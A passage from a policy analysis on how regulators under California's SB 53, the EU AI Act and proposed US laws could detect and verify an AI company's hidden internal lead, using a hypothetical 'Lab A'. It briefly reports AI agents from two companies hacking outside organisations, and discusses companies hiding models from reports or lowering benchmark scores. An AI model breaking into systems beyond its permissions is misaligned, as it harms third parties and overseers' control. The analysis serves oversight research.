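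The judge's reasoning would give less support to a law that made companies publish their methods. A hospital might use a list of data sources to decide whether a model suits medical work, but few customers could use Lab A's scoring rule. xAI's lawyers could also argue that a confidential filing would serve the state just as well. A model used only internally has no customers to inform, so the state would need another justification, such as public safety.

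Companies already file many confidential reports with American regulators, so a law requiring confidential disclosure of methods would have a better chance in court. Hattingh expects SB 53 and RAISE to withstand legal challenges better than AB 2013, because they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets. That exemption protects the laws in court, but it also leaves out the information that would best reveal a company's lead.

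### Publish the technique or keep it confidential?

Suppose a legislature did require Lab A to describe its technique and the fourfold gain. It would then have to decide who could read the description, and both answers have a serious cost:

1. Lab A is ahead because it has a technique that Lab B lacks.
2. A description good enough for outsiders to judge the technique is good enough to help Lab B copy it.
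3. If the government publishes the description, Lab B will read it, and the lead that the law was meant to reveal may end.
4. If the government keeps the description confidential, only one agency, or one state, will know about the lead.
5. Legislatures, courts, allied governments and citizens also make decisions that depend on who is ahead.
6. They will therefore make those decisions without information the government already has.

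Some people would welcome the end of Lab A's lead, since every company could then train more efficiently. But Lab A would have less reason to look for the next technique, and foreign developers would get this one without having to publish their own. Lab A might not lose its lead immediately, because Lab B's engineers would still need tacit know-how to make the technique work, as did the scientists who tried to build the TEA laser from published articles.

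Some drawbacks of confidentiality are harder to see. A court might treat Lab A and Lab B as equals in a competition case because they sell equally good products. The court could order Lab A to produce evidence under seal, but only if someone knew what to ask for. The agency that holds Lab A's confidential disclosures might also depend on Lab A's models for its own work, and outsiders could not tell whether that dependence had affected the agency's judgement.

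The weakest step is the claim that outsiders need a description of the technique. A legislator needs only the fourfold figure to know that Lab A is ahead. If the figure were published, Lab B would learn that such a gain was possible, which is useful to its researchers, but it would not learn how to achieve it.

The government could go further and publish combined figures. Suppose it sets ordinary efficiency at 1 and publishes the average for a group of companies. If the group contains only Lab A, at 4, and Lab B, at 1, the average is 2.5, and Lab B can work out Lab A's score. With five companies, one at 4 and the rest at 1, the average is 1.6. Lab B can then calculate that the other four average 1.75, so at least one is ahead, but it can't tell which one or by how much. The average also hides the size of the lead from legislators, so the government would do better to publish the gap between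 the best and the middle company as a broad range, such as "two to five times".

Delayed publication protects the method for as long as it is likely to matter. If Lab A stopped improving and Lab B's efficiency only doubled each year, Lab B would catch up in two years. Publishing the file after that would do Lab A little harm. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case used a similar delay. For ten years the EPA could not use a company's data on a new active ingredient to assess a rival's product without the company's permission, and for five more years the rival had to offer compensation. Delayed publication can't help a legislature respond to a current lead, but it lets citizens judge later whether officials acted sensibly on what they knew.

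Legislative oversight could inform elected representatives sooner. A small committee could receive the file in secret, as congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and could then change a law or a budget. Its members could not explain their reasons to voters, and they would need technical staff to question what the agency told them. But two institutions would know about the lead instead of one, and the committee would not depend on Lab A's models.

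Sharing between safety institutes would help allied governments in the same way. Britain and the United States have already tested models together, so it is practical. But such cooperation can stop quickly, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked companies to hold new models back from British testers. A formal agreement with fixed deadlines would be more dependable than the goodwill of the government in office.

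### A target for thieves

A government file on every leading company's methods would attract spies and criminals. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed the theft of background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency revealed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. The hackers later posted some of the stolen material online, after altering part of it.

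Thieves can also target the companies directly, so a government copy should be judged by how much risk it adds. It adds the most if one file covers several companies. Suppose five companies each have a different technique that doubles efficiency. A thief who broke into one company could double their own efficiency. A thief who stole the government's file could improve it by a factor of up to 32 if the gains multiplied, though the techniques would probably overlap.

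Sharing the file also increases the risk. If each agency that holds a copy has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance that at least one of five agencies suffers a breach is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.096, or nearly 10%.

Other regulators have long held secrets of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives detailed manufacturing processes from drug companies. After approving a drug, it publishes information about safety and effectiveness but keeps the manufacturing secrets confidential. It normally won't confirm that an unapproved application exists unless the company has done so. An ingredient supplier can file its recipe directly with the FDA, so the drug company never sees it. The same arrangement could help an AI developer that has promised to keep another firm's information confidential.

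A company that wants part of a document withheld from the public must give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the full text, a redacted version and a sworn statement of its reasons. The commission then decides whether to accept those reasons. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power. Access to sensitive information about the physical protection of nuclear plants generally requires both a background check and a need to know.

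The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged made health and safety data public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. The EPA could reveal a process only if doing so was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. An AI law could likewise make test results public and protect training methods.

These regulators need to know a company's process mainly to judge whether a product is safe. An agency that wants to know how far ahead Lab A is may not need to keep a description of the lab's process. With suitable inspection powers, its experts could read the description at Lab A's offices and take away only their estimate of the efficiency gain. Anyone who stole the agency's files would then learn that Lab A was about four times as efficient as its rivals, but not how to match it.

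## Checking whether companies report truthfully

Experts who read a description of Lab A's technique at the company's offices could check it against the company's code and training records. Most officials who receive disclosures have only what the company has written and must decide how much to trust it.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose Lab A tells a regulator that none of its in-house models is more capable than the ones it sells. With only this statement, the regulator has to take the company's word for it. A summary would also describe the tests Lab A ran and how the models scored. The evidence behind the summary would include test transcripts, training logs and records of which models employees use. With independent access, an outsider could search those records or run new tests.

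| Level | How Lab A could still mislead officials | Where officials can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | One false sentence | Published safety frameworks; the compute figure in an EU notice |
| Summary | Choosing which models and tests to cover | California's internal-use summaries and transparency reports; the EU's Model Documentation Form |
| Underlying evidence | Withholding or altering records | Parts of the EU's Model Reports; EU requests for information |
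| Independent access | Offering a weaker model | EU evaluations; voluntary government testing; to some extent, Illinois audits from 2028 |

Unless officials request more, companies mostly have to provide statements and summaries. The main exception is the EU's Model Report, which includes test results and random samples, but a company owes it when it puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the California or New York laws that lets officials check whether a company's summaries match what happens inside the company.

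Lying gets harder at each level. Lab A could deny training the model with one sentence in a letter, but to remove the training run from its records, it would have to explain what 11,700 chips were doing for 100 days. That explanation would also have to match its job schedules, electricity use and staff messages.

A company's statement has some value even if no one checks it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can also face a penalty for a false written claim, and an employee who knows the claim is false has a specific document to contradict.

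### Knowing what to ask for

A power to demand evidence helps only if officials know what to demand. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem, in which officials need information about a model to show that they have the authority to ask for that information.

This problem is hardest to solve for a company that has never sold anything, because regulators may not know it exists. It is easier for Lab A, which regulators already know because it sells other models. An official who has never heard of the in-house model could still ask Lab A to list every model above 10^25 FLOP that its staff have used in the past six months, including any that Lab A believes the law does not cover. Lab A might refuse to list those, but its refusal would suggest that it had some.

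### The EU's powers and their first use

The AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask such questions. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, sets out the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. They form a ladder:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a model's documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the Act.
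2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to correct a problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is itself a ground for a fine, and so is refusing access.

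The AI Office would learn far more about how Lab A chooses its training data from source code than from the few hundred words in the Form. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release. But it may do so only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, not to find out who is ahead.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the first step. The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which are to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

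In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

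*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies.

These inquiries began with break-ins, so they show that the Commission can follow up a known problem but don't show whether it can find a model it doesn't know about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but both the post and the notification came from the company after the break-in.

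The inquiries may also settle whether the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Lawyers told reporters in October that it does, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found similar doubts about the Commission's reach among legal experts in September. But Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission succeeds with that argument, it will find it easier to ask about a model that Lab A uses only for research.

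*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission could therefore still fine Lab A for a false answer long after the lab's lead had ended, although a fine that late would not help officials who had relied on the answer.

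### False statements and penalties in California

California relies more on punishing false statements than on looking for them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

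The ban does not cover lies about a lead as such. If Lab A falsely announced that its best model was a year behind Lab B's, the ban would not apply, because the claim would not concern catastrophic risk or the framework. Lab A would face more legal risk if it wrote that it had assessed "all our frontier models" and left one out. If it had assessed that model's internal use but omitted the assessment from its summary, it would also have failed to send a document the law requires.

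Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to inspect a company's computers, test its models or demand the evidence behind a summary. The attorney general can seek evidence in an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

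The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, after legislators cut it from $10 million. For a company with yearly turnover of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of turnover, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

On money alone, California's $1 million penalty is too small to make Lab A report a secret this valuable truthfully. The technique saves Lab A about $170 million on one training run, at the chip price assumed earlier. If Lab A reported it in confidence, it would lose that sum only if the information leaked. If Lab A puts the chance of a leak at 5%, reporting has an expected cost of $8.5 million, which is more than the $1 million penalty even if discovery is certain. A $300 million fine would outweigh that expected cost once the chance of discovery and punishment passed about 3%. Lab A would also have to consider its reputation.

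Penalties under a proposed federal law would add up faster. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A single violation that continued for nine months could cost Lab A about $67 million.

### The Carnegie study

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, advises California on how to put SB 53 into practice. It starts from a dilemma: governments that regulate AI too early may lock in poor rules, but serious harm may come while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

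The study sets three priorities for the state:

- It should strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims.
- It should make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.
- It should prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may cause an explosive rise in capability.

It also advises on decisions California must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports to examine first.

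The first priority would do the most to expose false reports, because California needs people who can recognise them. The third is most relevant to hidden leads, since a company that had automated its research could pull ahead of its rivals without releasing anything. More incident reports would not help with Lab A's model, because it causes no incidents.

Ziosi and co-authors say SB 53's approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims. But the statute itself relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. New York's RAISE Act follows the same "trust but verify" model, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and has the same weakness.

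Few people understand these systems, and they move between government and the AI companies. Since finishing work on the study, one of its writers has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, while one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise both to Cal OES and to the companies it has to check.

### Auditors

Illinois's audit requirement does not start until January 2028. If Lab A finished its model in January 2027, it could use the model for a year before any state required an audit.

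California has passed two audit laws, but neither requires AI developers to undergo an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

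In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up this work and recommend rules on mandatory verification and on auditors stationed inside companies. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and on 17 November Moses was still waiting for them to become public.

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that an audit can miss a hidden model. An auditor who starts with Lab A's list of models can check whether Lab A followed its framework for each of them, but won't find a model that is missing from the list. To find it, the auditor would have to start with records that Lab A keeps for other purposes, such as logs of what ran on its chips, and check which model each large job belonged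 to. Accountants use a similar method when they search a firm's later payments for unrecorded debts. An auditor whom Lab A chooses and pays has little reason to do this voluntarily, but an audit law could require it.

### Employees who report a company

People inside Lab A already know about the model, so they can tell officials what to ask for. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or power to investigate. If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court to stop it.

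Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies for whistleblower protection. Contractors, whom an earlier draft covered, lost it. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, but the information stays inside the company unless someone reports it externally.

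Suppose three people learn that Lab A assessed the risks of its in-house model and then left the assessment out of its April summary. SB 53 would protect a risk assessor on the staff who reported this to the attorney general. It would not cover an engineer who trains models, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the government. A contractor who tests models might not be protected by either law.

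SB 53 does not protect even the risk assessor who tells the attorney general about the fourfold gain if Lab A has broken no rule and its model endangers nobody. Lab A could also accuse the assessor of disclosing a trade secret. Disclosing a secret lead is therefore protected only when hiding it breaks a reporting duty, so broader reporting duties would also widen the protection for employees.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own. In the EU, the AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers, and the EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. But the directive might not protect an engineer in San Francisco from being dismissed under American law.

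Kwon and Casper add that an insider must notice a problem, realise that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career. A report is also more likely when more insiders know. If twelve researchers know about Lab A's model and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 31%. If 200 people know, a report is almost certain. Colleagues with the same loyalties and a stake in the same company do not act independently, so the real chances are probably lower.

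### Chip purchases and electricity use

Officials can also compare a company's reports with information from other businesses. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, and electricity suppliers know how much power a data centre uses. If Lab A owned 100,000 chips drawing 700 watts each, they would use 70 megawatts at full load, before cooling, so Lab A could not plausibly claim to own only 20,000.

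The comparison is too coarse to find the hidden model. Lab A's training run used 11,700 chips for 100 days, or 1.17 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the run would take only about 3% of them. Lab A could attribute that computing time to serving customers or running small experiments, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise.

Chip sales and electricity bills also can't reveal a technique, because Lab B could have identical records while being far less efficient. A better technique makes the run harder to detect. If Lab A were 25 times as efficient as Lab B, its run would use only about 0.5% of the year's chip-days.

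These outside records are most useful against a company that falsely reports its compute. According to Uuk, the open letter that called for such checks in the EU also urges the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### Nuclear plants and drug trials

Regulators in other industries see much more before anything goes wrong. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing.

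An inspector stationed at Lab A could see which models employees use without needing to know in advance what to request. Newsom asked officials to consider placing auditors inside companies, which would be the closest equivalent. A regulator knows where to send nuclear inspectors because a nuclear plant needs a licence and is hard to hide, but Lab A could run its model in a rented data centre on another continent. Nuclear inspectors can also compare temperatures and pressures with established limits, while no instrument measures how far one AI company is ahead of another.

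The drug comparison also fails because Lab A needs no permission to use its own model. A drug company sends its data to the FDA because it needs permission to test a drug on people and later to sell it. If Lab A doesn't send its data, a regulator has nothing to withhold. The drug system's requirement to file test plans before running the tests would still work well for AI companies. Officials would notice when a planned result was missing, though they would still miss a model that never appeared in a plan.

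### If Lab A left its model out of every report

Suppose Lab A's model took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, which is above both the EU's and California's thresholds, and the company never mentions the model. Cal OES would receive summaries about Lab A's other models that looked complete. The AI Office would receive accurate documents about its products, and government testers would get accurate scores for the models it sold. None of these officials would have an obvious reason to ask for more.

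Lab A's employees would be the most likely source of a leak. An employee might go to the attorney general or the press, or might take a job at Lab B. Lab B could then report the model through the AI Office's public complaint tool, but it would have to explain how it knew and might be sued over trade secrets. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might find the model by starting with the chip logs. If the model broke into someone else's network, the victim might find it sooner.

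An official could also ask Lab A for a list of all its models. A false answer to a formal EU request would expose the company to a fine. It would also create new potential witnesses, because the people who prepared the answer would know it was false.

Lab A's original model, trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, would be less likely to be discovered. It is below California's threshold, so Lab A could leave it out of reports there without violating SB 53, and employees would have no violation to report. In the EU, Lab A would have to notify the Commission only if the AI Act covers models used purely for a company's own research. An employee who wanted to report the missing notice would have to guess how the Court of Justice might rule on that question.

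## Proposals to measure an internal lead directly

California's internal-use summary covers catastrophic risk, so Lab A could write a truthful one without revealing how far its in-house model is ahead of its products or how much the model speeds up its research. Two groups of researchers have listed figures that companies could report on both. Several proposals for American law would require companies to disclose more, but only some would reveal an internal lead.

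### What companies would report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by the work they do, not by who can use them. They use the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. They treat these as a related but separate problem because outsiders find their capabilities especially hard to judge.

These items from their list would help an official judge a lead:

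- how the model relates to the company's public models, for example whether it is a distilled or fine-tuned version of one
- its scores on a few public benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks
- where its abilities differ greatly from those of the public models
- the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the past month (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it)
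- the kinds of tasks the model does, such as coding, AI research or generating training data
- how long it usually works without a person steering it: seconds, minutes, hours or days
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

A company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest four items to prioritize for companies that find the full list too demanding. Only one of the four, the difference in abilities between internal and public models, directly concerns a lead.

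To reveal a hidden lead, the inference figure would have to cover only unreleased models. If Lab A's engineers did all their research with a model that anyone could buy, that model would count as internally deployed, and Lab A could report a share of 90% without having any unreleased model.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company had and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That is reasonable for judging safety, but the start date is among the most useful facts a company could give for judging a lead, because it shows how long Lab A has had the model to itself.

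### Measuring the automation of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. It rates how easily companies could collect each measure and how commercially sensitive it would be. Six of the measures relate to a company's lead or its speed of research.

| Measure | What the company would report | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
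|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff survey | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| Researchers' time | The share spent on each activity, which software would track | Moderate | Low to moderate |
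| Distribution of compute | The amounts used for training, experiments, internal inference and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | High | Moderate |

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring Lab A's technique. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as only low to moderate because a leading company may want to advertise its progress. Lab A, which keeps its technique secret, would probably object to disclosure more strongly than that rating suggests, since a rival could learn from the figure how valuable the secret is.

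The capital share is simple to calculate but hard to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, its capital share is 75%. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But a 50% rise in the price of computing would also raise it, to about 82%, without any new automation. Chan and colleagues add that larger training runs and wasteful use of chips would raise it too, and recommend combining several measures because none is reliable alone.

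The measures may also understate a sudden acceleration. If automated tasks took no time and the remaining tasks took people as long as before, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast, and automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast. An official would see the automated share rise by five points while the speed of research doubled. Chan and colleagues warn of this effect when a single human task holds up the rest. They also note that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, so they may show a worrying trend late.

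Some of this reporting already happens voluntarily. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has published figures on productivity and on AI's role in its development work. OpenAI has published similar figures, including how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. A government that collected them would also have to decide at what level to act.

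### Three reports from Lab A

The figures in this example are invented. Lab A sells a public model that scores 50% on a broad test throughout the period. It files three reports about an unreleased model that its researchers use. An official adds the last column, using the relation between test scores and training compute that Mertens and colleagues estimated. This column shows how many times the public model's training compute Lab A would have needed to reach the higher score with the same methods.

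| Report | Share of internal inference on the unreleased model | Time it works without steering | Unreleased model's score | Gap, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 15% | Minutes | 56% | 2 |
| July | 35% | Hours | 62% | 4 |
| October | 60% | A day | 67% | 8 |

By October the official can infer that anyone judging Lab A by its public model underestimates it by a factor of about eight. If the October score were two points too high or too low, the true factor would be roughly six or ten. The calculation also relies on a relation drawn from models released by March 2025, so the result is a rough guide.

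The gap doubled from each report to the next. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated ordinary efficiency gains at twofold to tenfold a year. But this trend is based on only three reports. Lab A's researchers may also have been using an unfinished version in April, in which case some of the growth came from completing the training run and will not continue.

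The rising share of inference suggests that researchers find the model useful, but it overstates how much of the work the model does if each task takes more compute. If the unreleased model needs four times as much compute per task as the older one, 60% of the compute covers only 27% of the tasks. The longer periods without steering could mean that the model has become more capable or that Lab A has relaxed its rules.

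None of these figures explains the gap. Lab A might have trained the new model with eight times as much compute and no new ideas. If it also reported that the new model took twice as much training compute as the public one, the official could calculate

remaining efficiency gain = 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

Lab A's secret way of choosing training data would produce a fourfold gain, but so could better data, distillation from a third model, or more compute for each test answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their efficiency measure, which does not separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. Charnock and colleagues list a question about related models that could rule out distillation, but neither group asks a company to describe its technique.

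The official also can't tell whether people or the unreleased model found the improvement. The difference matters because a model that found one such technique might soon find another.

### Proposals for federal law

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has made the proposal closest to these measures. Its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would have to report confidentially to a federal regulator every quarter on the automation of their research, and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

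Companies would mainly report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI performed, would only supplement these figures. The regulator could examine a company's records. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

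ARI was still promoting the idea in October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a framework from the group that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

Under the August blueprint, Lab A's original model, at 5×10^25 FLOP, would not bring the company under the law. But if Lab A had ever trained a larger model and spent enough, it would have to report on the automation of all its research, whichever model did the work. A sudden change would also come to light much sooner under a four-day deadline than through California's quarterly summary. But if Lab A's engineers had invented the data-selection technique without AI's help, it would not count as a gain in automation, so Lab A could report low automation every quarter and still be four times as efficient as Lab B.

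*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a transparency bill that day. Under the bill, the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC has long experience of pursuing companies that mislead the public, but it would need technical staff to judge whether Lab A had calculated a score or a share of compute correctly.

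*The Great American AI Act* is a draft House bill dated 2 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". State attorneys general would still enforce the federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, according to a document that ArcaMax quotes.

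A duty to disclose catastrophic risks would leave much the same gap as SB 53 does. The bar on state laws might suspend California's internal-use summaries, leaving officials with less information unless the federal version also covered internal use. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the bar a "generational mistake". By August, the House effort appeared to have moved to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, hoped to add rules on containing models.

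Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes federal legislation that goes beyond reporting. It would place evaluators inside leading companies, require outside tests and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company would not have to rely on the company's figures.

Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would slow the growth of Lab A's lead and give officials time to study the model, provided they knew it existed. The plan remains an outline. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls its own regulator.

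### Strategy, races, benchmarks and cost

Lab B would learn from Lab A's three reports that a much stronger model was on the way and that Lab A had moved most of its internal inference to it. Charnock and colleagues accept that compute figures could expose a company's strategy, including a new training run long before the model's release. They suggest that companies share such details only with regulators and auditors, and that they wait a short time before publishing how their models are related.

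Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect Lab A's strategy, but they would also hide its lead. To detect a lead, a government has to receive each company's figures separately, even if it publishes only a total. It then has to choose between revealing a company's secret and keeping the information to itself.

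A related worry is that signs of acceleration could intensify a race. Charnock and colleagues would put compute figures that might have this effect in confidential reports, or share them under non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality may not be enough, because officials who learned that their country's leading company was falling behind a foreign one might press it to take more risks. But secrecy can also drive a race, because a lab may overestimate a rival's lead. The worry is a good reason not to publish every figure, but a weaker reason to oppose confidential reporting.

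Benchmark scores also become harder to interpret as models approach full marks, because small differences in score then represent large differences in ability. On the same relation as before, a rise from 95% to 97% would correspond to nearly five times as much training compute, but a few faulty questions could hide or create such a rise. Both groups of researchers see this saturation as a problem, and Charnock and colleagues think it may already be affecting RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro for the most capable models. The efficiency measure can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% becomes cheaper to reach every year while the best score stays at 75%.

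Companies can also raise their scores to look strong by training on questions similar to those in the test, or lower them to hide a lead by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Chan and colleagues recognise that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data themselves. Regulators could also write new, harder questions each year and keep them secret. Records of compute are harder to manipulate than test scores, because companies need accurate ones to plan their work and control costs. Officials would therefore have more reason to trust a growing gap in scores if compute records also showed rising use of the unreleased model.

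Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse test results and safety documents that the company already has. Charnock and colleagues also describe a proposal to make each report only as detailed as the latest change in capability or risk requires, so a quarter with little change would need only a short update. The inventory is also worth its cost because it would let an official see which models exist.

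The government would also need money. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. It also recommends that CAISI be able to advise senior officials directly.

### Comparing all the companies

Lab A's reports compare its unreleased model with its own product, so they can't show whether Lab A is ahead of Lab B. As a hypothetical example, Lab B might also report that in October its public model scored 55% and its unreleased model 60% on the same test.

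| | Lab A | Lab B | Which is ahead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 50% | 55% | Lab B, by 1.8 |
| Unreleased model | 67% | 60% | Lab A, by 2.4 |

An official who knew only the products would rank the two companies in the wrong order. Later reports would show whether Lab A's lead was growing. If its unreleased model doubled again by this measure by January while Lab B's improved by 50%, Lab A's advantage would grow from a factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

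So comparable figures would largely answer the fifth question for the abilities that the test covers, but they would be difficult to produce. Both companies would have to use the same definitions and run the same test at about the same time, with the same tools and the same compute per answer. If Lab A counted generating training data as internal inference and Lab B counted it as training, their reported shares would differ even if they did identical work. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons without standard methods could mislead, especially if they rely on judgement, as staff surveys do. ARI would let the regulator set the measurement rules and update them as research changes.

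A single outside tester could avoid some of these problems. In 2026, METR got access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of risk, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the first to compare companies in this way. With the same access, a tester could also give every model the same research tasks. The assessment shows that rivals will sometimes let the same outsider examine models they won't show one another.

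The comparison would still include only the companies that took part. If a third company with a better model stayed out, or trained its model abroad where the law didn't apply, the official would see that Lab A was ahead of Lab B and might wrongly conclude that Lab A was ahead of everyone.
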